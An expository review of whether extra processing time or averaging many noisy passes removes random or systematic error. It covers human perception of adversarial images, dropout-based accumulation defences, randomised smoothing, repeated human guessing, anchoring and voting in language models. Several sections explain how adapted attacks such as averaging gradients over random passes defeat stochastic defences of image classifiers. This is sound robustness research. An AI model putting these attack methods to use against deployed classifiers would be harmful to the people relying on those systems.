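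In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people online to sort pictures into nine kinds of animal. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds without a mask, and people could take as long as they liked to answer. The largest perturbations in the main tests had a length of 30, while two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart on the same scale. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly across the picture, would change each colour value by about 20 levels out of 255.

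At this size, perturbations designed with a robust network changed about 90% of people's answers. When the perturbations were aimed at a chosen category, people picked that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had very little effect. The supplement, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports that random perturbations raised errors only from 11.6% to 13.4%.

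The supplement also describes the most direct test of looking time, which used exposures from 17 to 800 milliseconds and perturbations of length 20. The share of changed answers was largely stable across exposures and at most modestly higher at the shortest ones, so looking longer did little to help people recover the original category.

If longer exposure means more evidence, neither simple form of bias predicts a flat line, because a head start would fade and a constant push stronger than the signal would cause more and more errors. But no mask followed the pictures, so the trace that a 17-millisecond flash leaves in the visual system may have supplied evidence after the picture had gone, and people had unlimited time to use it. The exposures may therefore have differed much less in evidence than in length. The flat line would also fit a mixture of pictures, some with a strong push and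 some with a weak one, if people had settled on an answer to nearly all of them even after the shortest exposure.

There is another reason to doubt that these answers are mistakes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a robust network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, then showed people a sample of the pictures that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that people would correctly label about 90% of all attacked pictures. They attribute the remaining 10% to pictures that no longer fit their original label, even though no colour value had changed by more than 8 levels.

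If a perturbation turns a blurry picture of a horse into an equally convincing picture of something else, looking longer cannot reveal the horse. Only outside information, such as the original photograph, could show that someone had altered the picture. To avoid this problem, Elsayed and colleagues used only perturbations that they judged would leave the object recognisable to anyone with enough time. That choice also makes longer viewing more likely to appear to correct the error.

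*L-WISE* (2024) uses the same technique to make pictures easier for people who are learning to classify them. Its small perturbations strengthen the evidence for the true category, so in the model they push in the same direction as the signal.

### Explanations that remain open

A weak constant push and a fading bias can look almost the same when people name a picture, but they differ when neither answer is right. In the table, the experimenter decides when the person must answer, and s = 1. The signal is 1 when people name a picture and 0 when neither answer is right. The constant push is 0.3 at every moment, while the fading bias is a one-off head start of 0.3.

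| Viewing time | Naming a clean picture: correct | Naming, with push: correct | Naming, with head start: correct | Neither right, with push: chooses target | Neither right, with head start: chooses target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 76% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 92% | 97% | 73% | 56% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 98% | 99.8% | 82% | 54% |

The push lowers naming accuracy by 8 points at first but by less than 2 with longer looks, even though it never weakens. People who recognise a picture after a long look may therefore still be receiving false evidence from it the whole time. On trials where neither answer is right, the same push influences answers more as people look longer. An experiment could use those trials to separate the two explanations by varying how long the picture stayed visible and masking it afterwards. Elsayed and colleagues kept the exposure nearly constant.

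If the signal usually outweighs a weak push, pictures with a weak signal should be easier to attack. A 2022 workshop abstract, *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models*, gives some support for this. Networks were more robust to attacks on pictures that people recognise quickly than on those that take several seconds, and defences helped more with the quick ones. The abstract measured robustness as the area under a curve of accuracy against attack strength, so the difference may partly reflect lower accuracy on the hard pictures before any attack. It also compares different pictures, so it does not show that looking longer at one of them protects against attack.

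When the signal and the push nearly cancel, the model predicts that people will answer slowly and disagree with each other. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used networks to create pictures on the border between categories, and found that response times correlated with how much people disagreed. Ordinary ambiguous pictures would produce the same correlation, so this result does not show how a bias changes during a decision. Fitting an accumulation model to people's responses to adversarial pictures could estimate the head start and the push separately, but no one appears to have published such a fit.

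The remaining possibility is that later processing interprets the picture differently, for instance by relying more on overall shape and less on fine texture. Both v and b would then change partway through the decision. Elsayed and colleagues raise this possibility, suggesting that feedback in the visual system may make people with unlimited time more robust. They also suggest that people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that can't be found using networks without feedback. The strong effects that Gaziv and colleagues later found at exposures of up to 800 milliseconds make this second explanation harder to dismiss, although their networks had no feedback either.

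## Can averaging many noisy passes defend a neural network?

An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer on every pass over the same picture, so several research groups have added noise to a network and combined the results of many passes, much as a person might use extra time. The noise often helps against attacks designed without accounting for it. Averaging mostly removes errors that the noise caused, and an attacker who also averages over many passes can usually cancel the noise's benefit.

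### A network that accumulates evidence

In *DDDM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) built a dropout-based drift-diffusion model. They left dropout on while an ordinary classifier labelled pictures, so each pass used a different random selection of the network's units. In their main setting for handwritten digits, the dropout rate was 20% during training and 60% during testing.

Each pass gives every digit a confidence score, and the system keeps only the three highest-scoring digits, in order. If a pass ranks 4 first, 3 second and 5 third, the result is "435". The researchers had already counted how often each result appeared when the network processed clean training pictures of each digit. If "435" appeared on 2% of passes over fours and 0.1% of passes over threes, a pass that produces "435" multiplies the odds of a four against a three by 20.

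All ten digits start out equally likely, and each pass updates their probabilities by Bayes' theorem. The process stops when one digit's probability reaches 0.99. If that hasn't happened after 25 passes, the system chooses the most probable digit.

This extends Wald and Barnard's sequential test from two hypotheses to ten. But the counts come from clean pictures, so the system can be overconfident about an altered picture, as can any decider that doesn't know the data have shifted.

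### What the noise does and what the averaging does

Chen and colleagues tested the system on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. One of their main attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes a picture in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error, and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The limit was 30% of the brightness range for the digits and 8 levels out of 255 for the photographs. The table shows accuracy when the same dropout setting is used against every attack on a dataset.

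| Pictures | No defence | Dropout, one pass | Dropout with accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clean | 98.1% | 85.9% | 98.2% |
| Digits, PGD | 0.0% | 36.4% | 51.7% |
| Digits, smallest change that fools the network | 1.7% | 85.4% | 97.9% |
| Digits, rotated and shifted | 0.4% | 30.2% | 36.7% |
| Photographs, clean | 89.7% | 86.9% | 89.3% |
| Photographs, PGD | 5.2% | 35.9% | 36.8% |
| Photographs, rotated and shifted | 8.9% | 36.9% | 37.6% |

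On clean digits, dropout lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, and accumulation restores it. Against PGD, a single pass with dropout raises accuracy by 36 points on digits and 31 on photographs. Accumulation adds another 15 points on digits but only 1 on photographs. With the best dropout rates for PGD on photographs, accuracy was 68.5% with or without accumulation.

Dropout must do more than add noise around the attacker's false evidence. If it only added noise, the average evidence would still favour the wrong digit, and accumulation would push accuracy from 36% back towards zero. Accuracy rose to 52% instead, so the average evidence under dropout seems to favour the right answer for about half of the attacked digits. For example, the figures would fit if the network classified 52% of the digits correctly on 65% of passes and the other 48% correctly on only 5% of passes. Accumulation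 would then make the network almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second.

In the model's terms, dropout changes the drift, and accumulation removes noise, most of which dropout introduced. This fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the gain on photographs was small because dropout in six layers of a large network adds too little randomness for accumulation to show its full effect.

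Accumulation works best against the attack in the third row of the table. That attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so the altered picture ends up just over the network's decision boundary. A slight change in the average evidence is enough to move it back to the correct side.

On other kinds of data, accumulation's advantage over dropout varies. On recordings of spoken words, accuracy under attack was 5.2% undefended, 68.4% with dropout and 70.6% with accumulation. On film reviews that the network had to label as positive or negative, the figures were 1.7%, 22.1% and 86.8%.

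An ordinary majority vote could not produce that last jump, because if passes are right 22% of the time on average, they can be mostly right on at most 44% of the reviews. Perhaps the attack queried the random classifier until it happened to give one wrong answer, which fresh passes would then correct. In that case, the jump would show that the attack was weak against a random target, not that accumulation had overcome a consistent error.

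### Attackers can average too

The other results are stronger evidence if the attacks were adapted, that is, designed by someone who knew about the defence and aimed at the whole system, but they do not appear to have been. Chen and colleagues list no averaging over dropout in their attack settings. The project's code page, posted by XiYuan68, describes attacking the network first and then running the accumulation on its saved predictions.

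Chen and colleagues hoped that dropout would make attacks harder by randomly disturbing the landscape that an attacker has to search. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already shown why this kind of protection is unreliable. PGD relies on the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the pixels most increases the error. In a random network, each pass gives a somewhat different gradient, so an attack that uses one pass per step may wander. The attacker can fix this by running k passes and averaging:

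average gradient = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k) / k

An attacker can average the gradient over k noisy passes, which keeps the part that all passes share and shrinks the random part in proportion to 1/√k. This method is called expectation over transformation. The arithmetic is the same as in evidence accumulation, but the attacker uses it to find a perturbation that acts as a shift in drift across the defender's passes.

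Athalye and colleagues tried this on stochastic activation pruning, a defence much like dropout at test time but more likely to keep the most active units. Its designers had tested it only against a single-step attack. The adapted attack, which averaged ten passes per step, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with the same limit of 8 levels that Chen and colleagues used. Accuracy stayed below 10% even if a picture counted as correct when at least one of ten passes was right.

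Another defence randomly resized each photograph and added a border of random width. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation reduced accuracy to 0%, even though a picture counted as a success only if it fooled the network on all ten passes. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference. Seven relied on making gradients hard to use, and the adapted attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

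Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, come closest to an adapted test of Chen and colleagues' idea. They attacked Bayesian neural networks, which have a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single one, and average their predictions over random draws from those ranges. One method they tested, Monte Carlo dropout, draws at random by leaving dropout on at test time. Each step of the attack was designed to increase the error of the average prediction over ten draws, while the defender averaged a hundred draws.

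| Defence | Digits, PGD | CIFAR-10 photographs, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, dropout with accumulation, attack without averaging | 51.7% | 36.8% |
| Feng and colleagues, dropout with averaging, attack with averaging | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Feng and colleagues, no randomness | 1.1% | 4.7% |

With the same perturbation limits in all three rows, averaging a hundred random passes gave no visible advantage over a network with no randomness. This comparison does not directly test Chen and colleagues' system, because the networks differ and Feng and colleagues averaged predictions instead of accumulating them to a threshold.

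Feng and colleagues also re-examined earlier reports that Bayesian networks resist attack. One had reported 97% accuracy on digits under PGD. Accuracy fell to 2.2% after they corrected errors in the code, some of which had left the attack without a usable gradient.

The spread of the predictions didn't reveal the attack either. Feng and colleagues mixed clean and attacked photographs and had the dropout network reject the ones it was least certain about. It scored 22.9%, on a scale where random rejection scores 50% and the worst possible detector scores 12.5%. The network was more certain about the attacked photographs than the clean ones, even though the attack was designed only to reduce accuracy.

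Combining several views has not worked much better. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) designed attacks adapted to an ensemble whose members each receive a differently transformed picture, and concluded that the ensemble was less robust than expected. The more recent *Ensemble everything everywhere*, inspired by the eye's small movements, combined views at several resolutions and reported high robustness against a strong standard set of attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) built a stronger adapted attack and found that the high robustness did not hold.

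### The defenders' reply

Some defenders answer that averaging does not always help the attacker. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) tested a standard version of expectation over transformation against a model that randomly perturbs each input image, and found that this method did not weaken the defence. It adds that the method is not guaranteed to overcome every kind of randomness.

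One failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a defence has to withstand every attack within the stated limits. Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of unusable gradients, such as single-step attacks that outperform repeated ones. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, so their absence is not proof.

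Noise can also help by changing what a network learns, and this needs no averaging at test time. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, added noise to an early layer of a network that classifies small pictures of clothing. They made the noise strongest along the directions an attack had moved the layer's activity, then retrained the later layers to work with it. Under a strong version of PGD, accuracy was 55% with this noise, 24% with equally strong noise that lacked this structure, and 0% with no noise.

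The later layers learned new weights, so both v and b may have changed. The noise helped, but stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean pictures. An attack that averaged over the noise would be a stricter test of how much of the gain is real.

### A guarantee against small perturbations

Randomised smoothing is a defence that even an attacker with unlimited averaging cannot beat, provided that the perturbation is small enough. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation shorter than a radius R can change the winner of this vote:

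R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

As before, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Of the noisy copies, a share p_A receive the most common label and a share p_B receive the second most common.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker limited to a change of this size could change one colour value by 163 levels out of 255, or a thousand values by about 5 levels each.

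The proof works because moving the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. If the move is short compared with the width of the cloud, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and no classifier can treat them very differently. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes. It is a linear one whose boundary lies directly across the attacker's path, and after a perturbation δ its share of correct votes falls to

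Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ)

This has the same form as the formula for answering at a fixed time, with Φ⁻¹(p_A) corresponding to the signal v and |δ|/σ to the shift b. The guarantee holds exactly when the shift is smaller than the signal. The table applies this to the cat example, for the classifier that loses the most votes.

| Length of perturbation | One noisy copy correct | Majority of 25 correct | Majority of 1,001 correct |
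|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 61% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 41% | 19% | under 0.1% |

More copies make the vote more reliable inside the radius of 0.64, but outside it they make the wrong answer more certain. The radius depends on the noise, on how well the network classifies noisy pictures, and on the limit placed on the attacker. Repetition only measures the vote shares more precisely. Without noise, every copy would receive the same label, so adding copies would guarantee nothing.

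More noise makes a given perturbation smaller relative to the noise, but it also makes the picture harder to recognize, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy pictures. That training may also lead a network to rely on more robust features, which matters because voting alone helps only if the inputs the network gets wrong form small pockets.

The number of noisy copies needed to prove a guarantee rises steeply with its radius. The defender can only estimate p_A from a sample, so the sample size limits the radius that can be proved, even if every copy gets the same label. At 99.9% confidence, that limit is 1.5σ with 100 copies and only 3.8σ with 100,000.

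Giving an answer without a guarantee takes much less computation, but the procedure gives no answer when the vote is too close. This happened on 12% of ordinary photographs with 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by altering a picture to bring the vote closer to an even split, much as a push that cancels the signal leaves a decider at chance.

### How much smoothing can certify

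Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. These radii are small. Tests of attacks commonly allow each colour value to change by up to 8 levels out of 255, and changing every value in a standard-size photograph by that much gives a perturbation of length 12.

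Newer systems often pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trained the classifier to cope with the denoiser's mistakes, which raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. A single noise level for all pictures cannot do well at both small and large radii, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the level vary, though it still uses 10,000 noisy copies per picture.

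*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports larger gains, with certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 69.8% and 29.2%. These radii add up the sizes of all the pixel changes, which limits the attacker more strictly than the length Cohen and colleagues use, so the figures are not comparable with theirs. The method is also nearly ten times faster, because it calculates the effect of the noise by treating the network as linear near each picture. Its certificates presumably depend on how accurate that approximation is.

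Once noise is added, extra passes improve accuracy under attack. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), increasing the number of noisy copies from 25 to 400 raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points and took eight times as long. Some of that gain may come from having fewer votes that were too close to decide.

In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Voting itself could cause this drop, which the paper calls perhaps surprising. If one noisy pass labels a picture correctly 40% of the time, and the wrong passes mostly agree on the same label, a vote among five will usually be wrong.

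### A network with human response patterns

Accumulating noisy passes has also produced a good model of how people decide, which is different from resisting attacks. In *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) built a network that draws new random weights for every pass. It keeps a separate total for each possible answer and stops when one total reaches a threshold, so the number of passes serves as its response time. A higher threshold makes it slower and slightly more accurate.

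The researchers compared RTNet with 60 people who identified handwritten digits from 1 to 8, hidden in random pixel noise and shown for 300 milliseconds. Each person saw 480 pictures twice, with instructions to be fast on half of them and accurate on the other half. When shown the same picture again, people gave a different answer 36% of the time, and RTNet did so 20% of the time. Like people, RTNet took longer and made more mistakes on harder pictures. It also took longer to give wrong answers than correct ones, and was less confident in them.

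RTNet also predicted which individual pictures people would find hard. As a benchmark, Rafiei and colleagues used the correlation between each person and the average of the other 59 people. RTNet's predictions reached 63% of that benchmark for accuracy, 80% for response time and 65% for confidence, well ahead of three other networks that can vary their processing time. A newer network in *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer* outperforms RTNet on data from the same experiment.

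Rafiei and colleagues tested RTNet with random noise but reported no test with adversarial pictures. Its human-like timing is therefore not evidence that it resists attacks as people do. RTNet draws its weights from a Bayesian neural network, a kind of network that Feng and colleagues attacked successfully, so an adapted attack may well work on RTNet too.

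## Does thinking longer remove random errors or systematic ones?

Averaging many noisy passes helps a classifier only with errors that differ between passes. The same limit applies to people who guess twice and to language models that answer repeatedly, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. It is less clear whether the limit applies to thinking longer, because a second thought may repeat the first or draw on something new.

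### Guessing twice

In 2008 Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. They estimated that an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from someone else, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much.

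A Dutch casino chain later ran the same kind of test at the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors guessed how many small objects filled a transparent container, and those who came closest shared €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed the 1.2 million entries. They measured squared error on a logarithmic scale because people's guesses tend to be wrong by a factor rather than a fixed amount. In 2013 the error was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two.

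To find out how far this could go, they split the error of each guess into three parts:

error = μ + u + v

Here μ is a bias that everyone shares, u is one person's own bias, and v is noise that changes with every guess. Let τ² be the variance of u between people and σ² the variance of v. If one person could guess an unlimited number of times, the noise would vanish and the expected squared error would be μ² + τ². Averaging one guess from each of T people gives μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T. The two are equal when

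T = 1 + σ²/τ²

After adjusting for improvement in people's guesses over time, van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that averaging unlimited guesses from one person is as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.46 to 1.57 people. It is therefore less accurate than averaging one guess each from two people. These estimates also imply that the variance of personal bias is about twice that of noise, so most of the difference between people's guesses would remain however many times each person guessed.

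Neither method changes the shared bias μ, so it drops out of the comparison. On the logarithmic scale, the average of all guesses was 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015, when more than 160,000 people took part. More guesses of the same kind, from the same people or others like them, would not have brought these averages closer to the truth.

Averaging two guesses helped more when people waited between them. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both at once and about 0.5 when several weeks passed. By the formula for correlated samples, averaging two guesses removes 10% of their variance at a correlation of 0.8 and 25% at 0.5. But the players chose their own delays and may have used the time to talk to each other. Van Dolder and van den Assem also note that a preregistered replication attempt did not find the benefit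 from delay that Vul and Pashler reported.

### Making the second guess different

If repetition leaves personal bias in place, a person might do better by deliberately drawing on other knowledge. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, had 101 students guess the dates of 40 historical events. About half then simply guessed again. The others first had to assume that their original answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and guess again on that basis.

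| Second guess, averaged with the first | Gain in accuracy | Pairs on opposite sides of the true date |
|---|---|---|
| The same person guesses again | 0.3 points | 7.9% |
| The same person assumes the first guess was wrong | 4.1 points | 13.6% |
| Another person's guess | 7.1 points | 17.6% |

The last column helps explain the gains. Suppose the true date is 1800. Guesses of 1820 and 1840 are wrong by 30 years on average, and so is their midpoint, 1830. Guesses of 1820 and 1760 are also wrong by 30 years on average, but their midpoint, 1790, is wrong by only 10. Noise can put two guesses on opposite sides of the truth, and so can two different biases. Herzog and Hertwig assume that people who simply guess again use roughly the same knowledge and so keep the same systematic error.

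Critics who reanalysed the data disputed the comparison. The students who just guessed again often repeated their first answer exactly, and anyone who does so on more than half the questions necessarily has a median gain of zero. The difference between the two groups disappeared on accuracy measures that do not depend on how often people repeat themselves. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that arguing with oneself removes personal bias, although the principle is sound if the second guess uses different knowledge. *Reducing the Sampling Dependency Between Visual Numerosity Estimates Improves Aggregated Estimation Accuracy* (Azarov, Sanborn and colleagues, 2025) reports a related benefit when people estimate how many items they see.

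### Anchoring as unfinished sampling

Some systematic errors should shrink as a person keeps thinking. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People gave higher estimates after a high number, even though they had seen that the number was random, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

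Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, explain anchoring as a search that stops too soon. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, sets out the steps. The person starts with the anchor as an estimate and considers a random change to it. If the new value is more plausible, given what the person knows, the person adopts it. If it is less plausible, the person adopts it only some of the time. For example, a value half as plausible is adopted half the time. Statisticians use this procedure, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. After enough steps, how often the estimate takes each value is proportional to that value's plausibility, regardless of the starting point.

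Each step multiplies an upper limit on the error by a constant factor below 1. If that factor were 0.9 and the anchor were 50 units from where the search would settle, the limit would be about 17 units after 10 steps, 6 after 20 and 0.3 after 50. Every step takes the same amount of time but removes less error than the one before, so a person who values time will sensibly stop while some bias remains.

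In this account, extra time weakens an anchor as it does a starting-point bias, although the anchor's influence fades instead of being outweighed. But the search settles on what the person believes, which may be wrong. Someone who thinks Africa has 30 countries will move steadily from any anchor towards an estimate based on that mistake.

*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) tested the theory by varying the penalties for time and error. People predicted when a bus would leave, after seeing ten earlier departures. In some blocks they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. The table shows what share of the distance from the estimated anchor to the actual departure time their predictions covered.

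| Condition | People's own starting guess | Anchor supplied by a question |
|---|---|---|
| Time free, errors free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Time free, errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Time costly, errors costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |

People moved further when errors were costly and less far when time was costly. The experimenters set these costs, so this is good evidence that thinking longer reduces a bias. The percentages probably exaggerate the bias, though, because each bus's departure was partly random, and a sensible forecaster who cannot foresee an unusually long delay will predict something nearer the average. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than how far the percentages are from 100%.

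Other experiments fit the theory less well. According to Lieder's review, paying people for accuracy has usually failed to reduce the pull of an anchor that someone else supplied. In 2010 Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson found that motivation helped only if people knew in which direction to adjust. Under a rival account, selective accessibility, comparing a quantity with the anchor brings to mind facts that agree with the anchor. The anchor would then work more like a drift shift, because it would bias each new piece of remembered evidence, and thinking for longer would not by itself undo it. Both mechanisms could operate, in proportions that vary with the question.

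### Reasoners who are right from the start

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Psychologists long used this problem to illustrate a quick, biased intuition that people need slower thought to correct.

In 2019 Bago and De Neys tested that idea by asking people to answer twice. People had to give the first answer quickly while holding a pattern in memory, which left little capacity for deliberation. They could then think for as long as they liked before answering again. Many of those who ended with the right answer had already given it the first time.

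These people made no error for deliberation to correct. Comparing quick thinkers with slow ones, or final answers with typical first answers, can therefore overstate how many errors deliberation corrects. To tell whether it corrected an error, an experimenter needs both the first and the final answer from the same person. Some people did change a wrong answer to the right one, so the studies do not rule out that thinking sometimes corrects a bias.

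In terms of the diffusion model, the average evidence may have a different sign for different people. For someone who knows how to set up the sum, the evidence drifts towards 5 cents from the start, and for someone who reads "$1 more" as "$1", it drifts towards 10 cents. More time would then make each of them surer of a different answer.

### Voting among a model's answers

Language models make it easy to collect many different attempts at one question. In 2023 Wang, Wei and colleagues described self-consistency, a method that samples many chains of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, it raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points over a single chain.

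Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is independent. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Chance that one attempt is right | 11 votes | 101 votes | 1,001 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Voting over more attempts makes the final answer more likely to be the one the model already gives most often, whether that answer is right or wrong. When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 40% of attempts are right and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong answers, a vote over 101 attempts will almost always pick the right one.

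A model's overall accuracy does not reveal how much voting will help. Imagine three models that each answer 70% of 100 two-option questions correctly.

| How the model answers | One attempt | Vote among 101 | Variance as a share of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 70 questions, always wrong on 30 | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Right 70% of the time on every question | 70% | over 99.9% | 70% |
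| Always right on 50 questions, right 40% of the time on the other 50 | 70% | 51% | 40% |

In the last row, random variation accounts for 40% of the squared error, yet voting makes the model less accurate. Averaging can remove this variance, but that does not guarantee more right answers. Averaging lowers the squared error because a model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% is closer to the truth than one that confidently picks the wrong answer. A vote ignores that 40% and picks the wrong answer nearly every time.

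### Variance and bias in reasoning models

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured systematic and random error in real models to learn whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025 and since overtaken by stronger models.

The tasks included GPQA, which has difficult science questions with four options each, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. The models also fixed bugs in real software and answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being switched off. On one safety question, chosen because the answers to it varied a lot, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt.

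The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the answers varied partly because the prompt changed and partly because the model chooses words at random. They split the error into bias and variance, and called the share due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 when the model errs the same way every time and 1 when all its error comes from inconsistency. Most of their results use a version of the split suited to probabilities, and a version based on squared error gave similar results.

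The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option, and averaged these probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. This must happen mathematically for independent answers under squared error, so the experiment confirms that the samples behaved as expected but reveals nothing new about how the model reasons. It does show that a language model's answers, like the casino guesses, can contain error that averaging doesn't remove.

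### Long answers and large budgets

Hägele and colleagues also studied reasoning length in two ways, with seemingly opposite results. For each GPQA question, they compared the attempts that happened to be longer than the median with the shorter ones. Variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer attempts. Then they raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a user ask a model to think more. Accuracy improved, and the share of error due to variance fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

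The findings are compatible because only changing the budget is an intervention, like delaying rewards to slow the monkeys down. When a model writes more than usual on the same budget, it may have tried an approach that failed or gone back and forth between options. That difficulty would make the answer both longer and less predictable. A larger budget changes every attempt, including those that would have gone smoothly without it.

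The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors could still be more random, because variance's share of the squared error also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model picks the right option 60% of the time. If all its mistakes fall on one wrong option, variance accounts for 60% of the squared error. If they are spread evenly over three wrong options, variance accounts for 73%.

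A larger reasoning budget may also reduce systematic error, which averaging separate answers cannot do. If total error falls from 100 to 80 while the variance share falls only from 60% to 58%, variance drops from 60 to about 46 and bias drops from 40 to about 34. A clear gain in accuracy with only a slight fall in the variance share therefore suggests that the extra reasoning removed some systematic error as well.

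It is uncertain how a budget achieves this, because the companies do not publish how the setting works. Hägele and colleagues think the likely reason is that models with a larger budget go back and correct their mistakes. They counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait", a rough sign of such checking, and found no clear relation to variance on GPQA. On MMLU, more frequent use went with a larger variance share. Qwen3 may write "Wait" as often when it is confused as when it is correcting a mistake.

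As the Qwen3 models grew, the share of error due to variance fell on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, it tended to rise because bias shrank faster than variance, although the trend was noisy. A larger model can therefore make fewer errors of both kinds, while averaging can correct a larger share of those that remain.

### When more thinking makes answers worse

In 2025 Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues lengthened models' reasoning by inserting prompts such as "Wait" whenever a model was about to finish. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. They argue that the added thinking made the answers more variable, and that the early gains came from this variability rather than from better reasoning.

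A model can answer accurately more often without becoming less biased. Suppose its numerical answers follow a bell curve centred one unit from the truth. If they cluster tightly, they almost never land near the truth. Widening the spread puts more of them near it until the standard deviation reaches one unit, where about 2.2 times as many land close to the truth as at half a unit. Widening it further reduces the number, and at four units fewer land close to the truth than at half a unit. The bias is one unit throughout, so a rise in accuracy does not by itself show that thinking has reduced it.

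For the same total amount of text, Ghosal and colleagues got better results by sampling several separate chains and taking a vote than by extending one chain, with accuracy rising by up to 20%. We would expect this if extending a chain adds noise and voting removes it. But they extended chains by inserting a word, which is a crude way to make a model think longer, and the result may not apply to models that have learned to use a larger thinking budget well.

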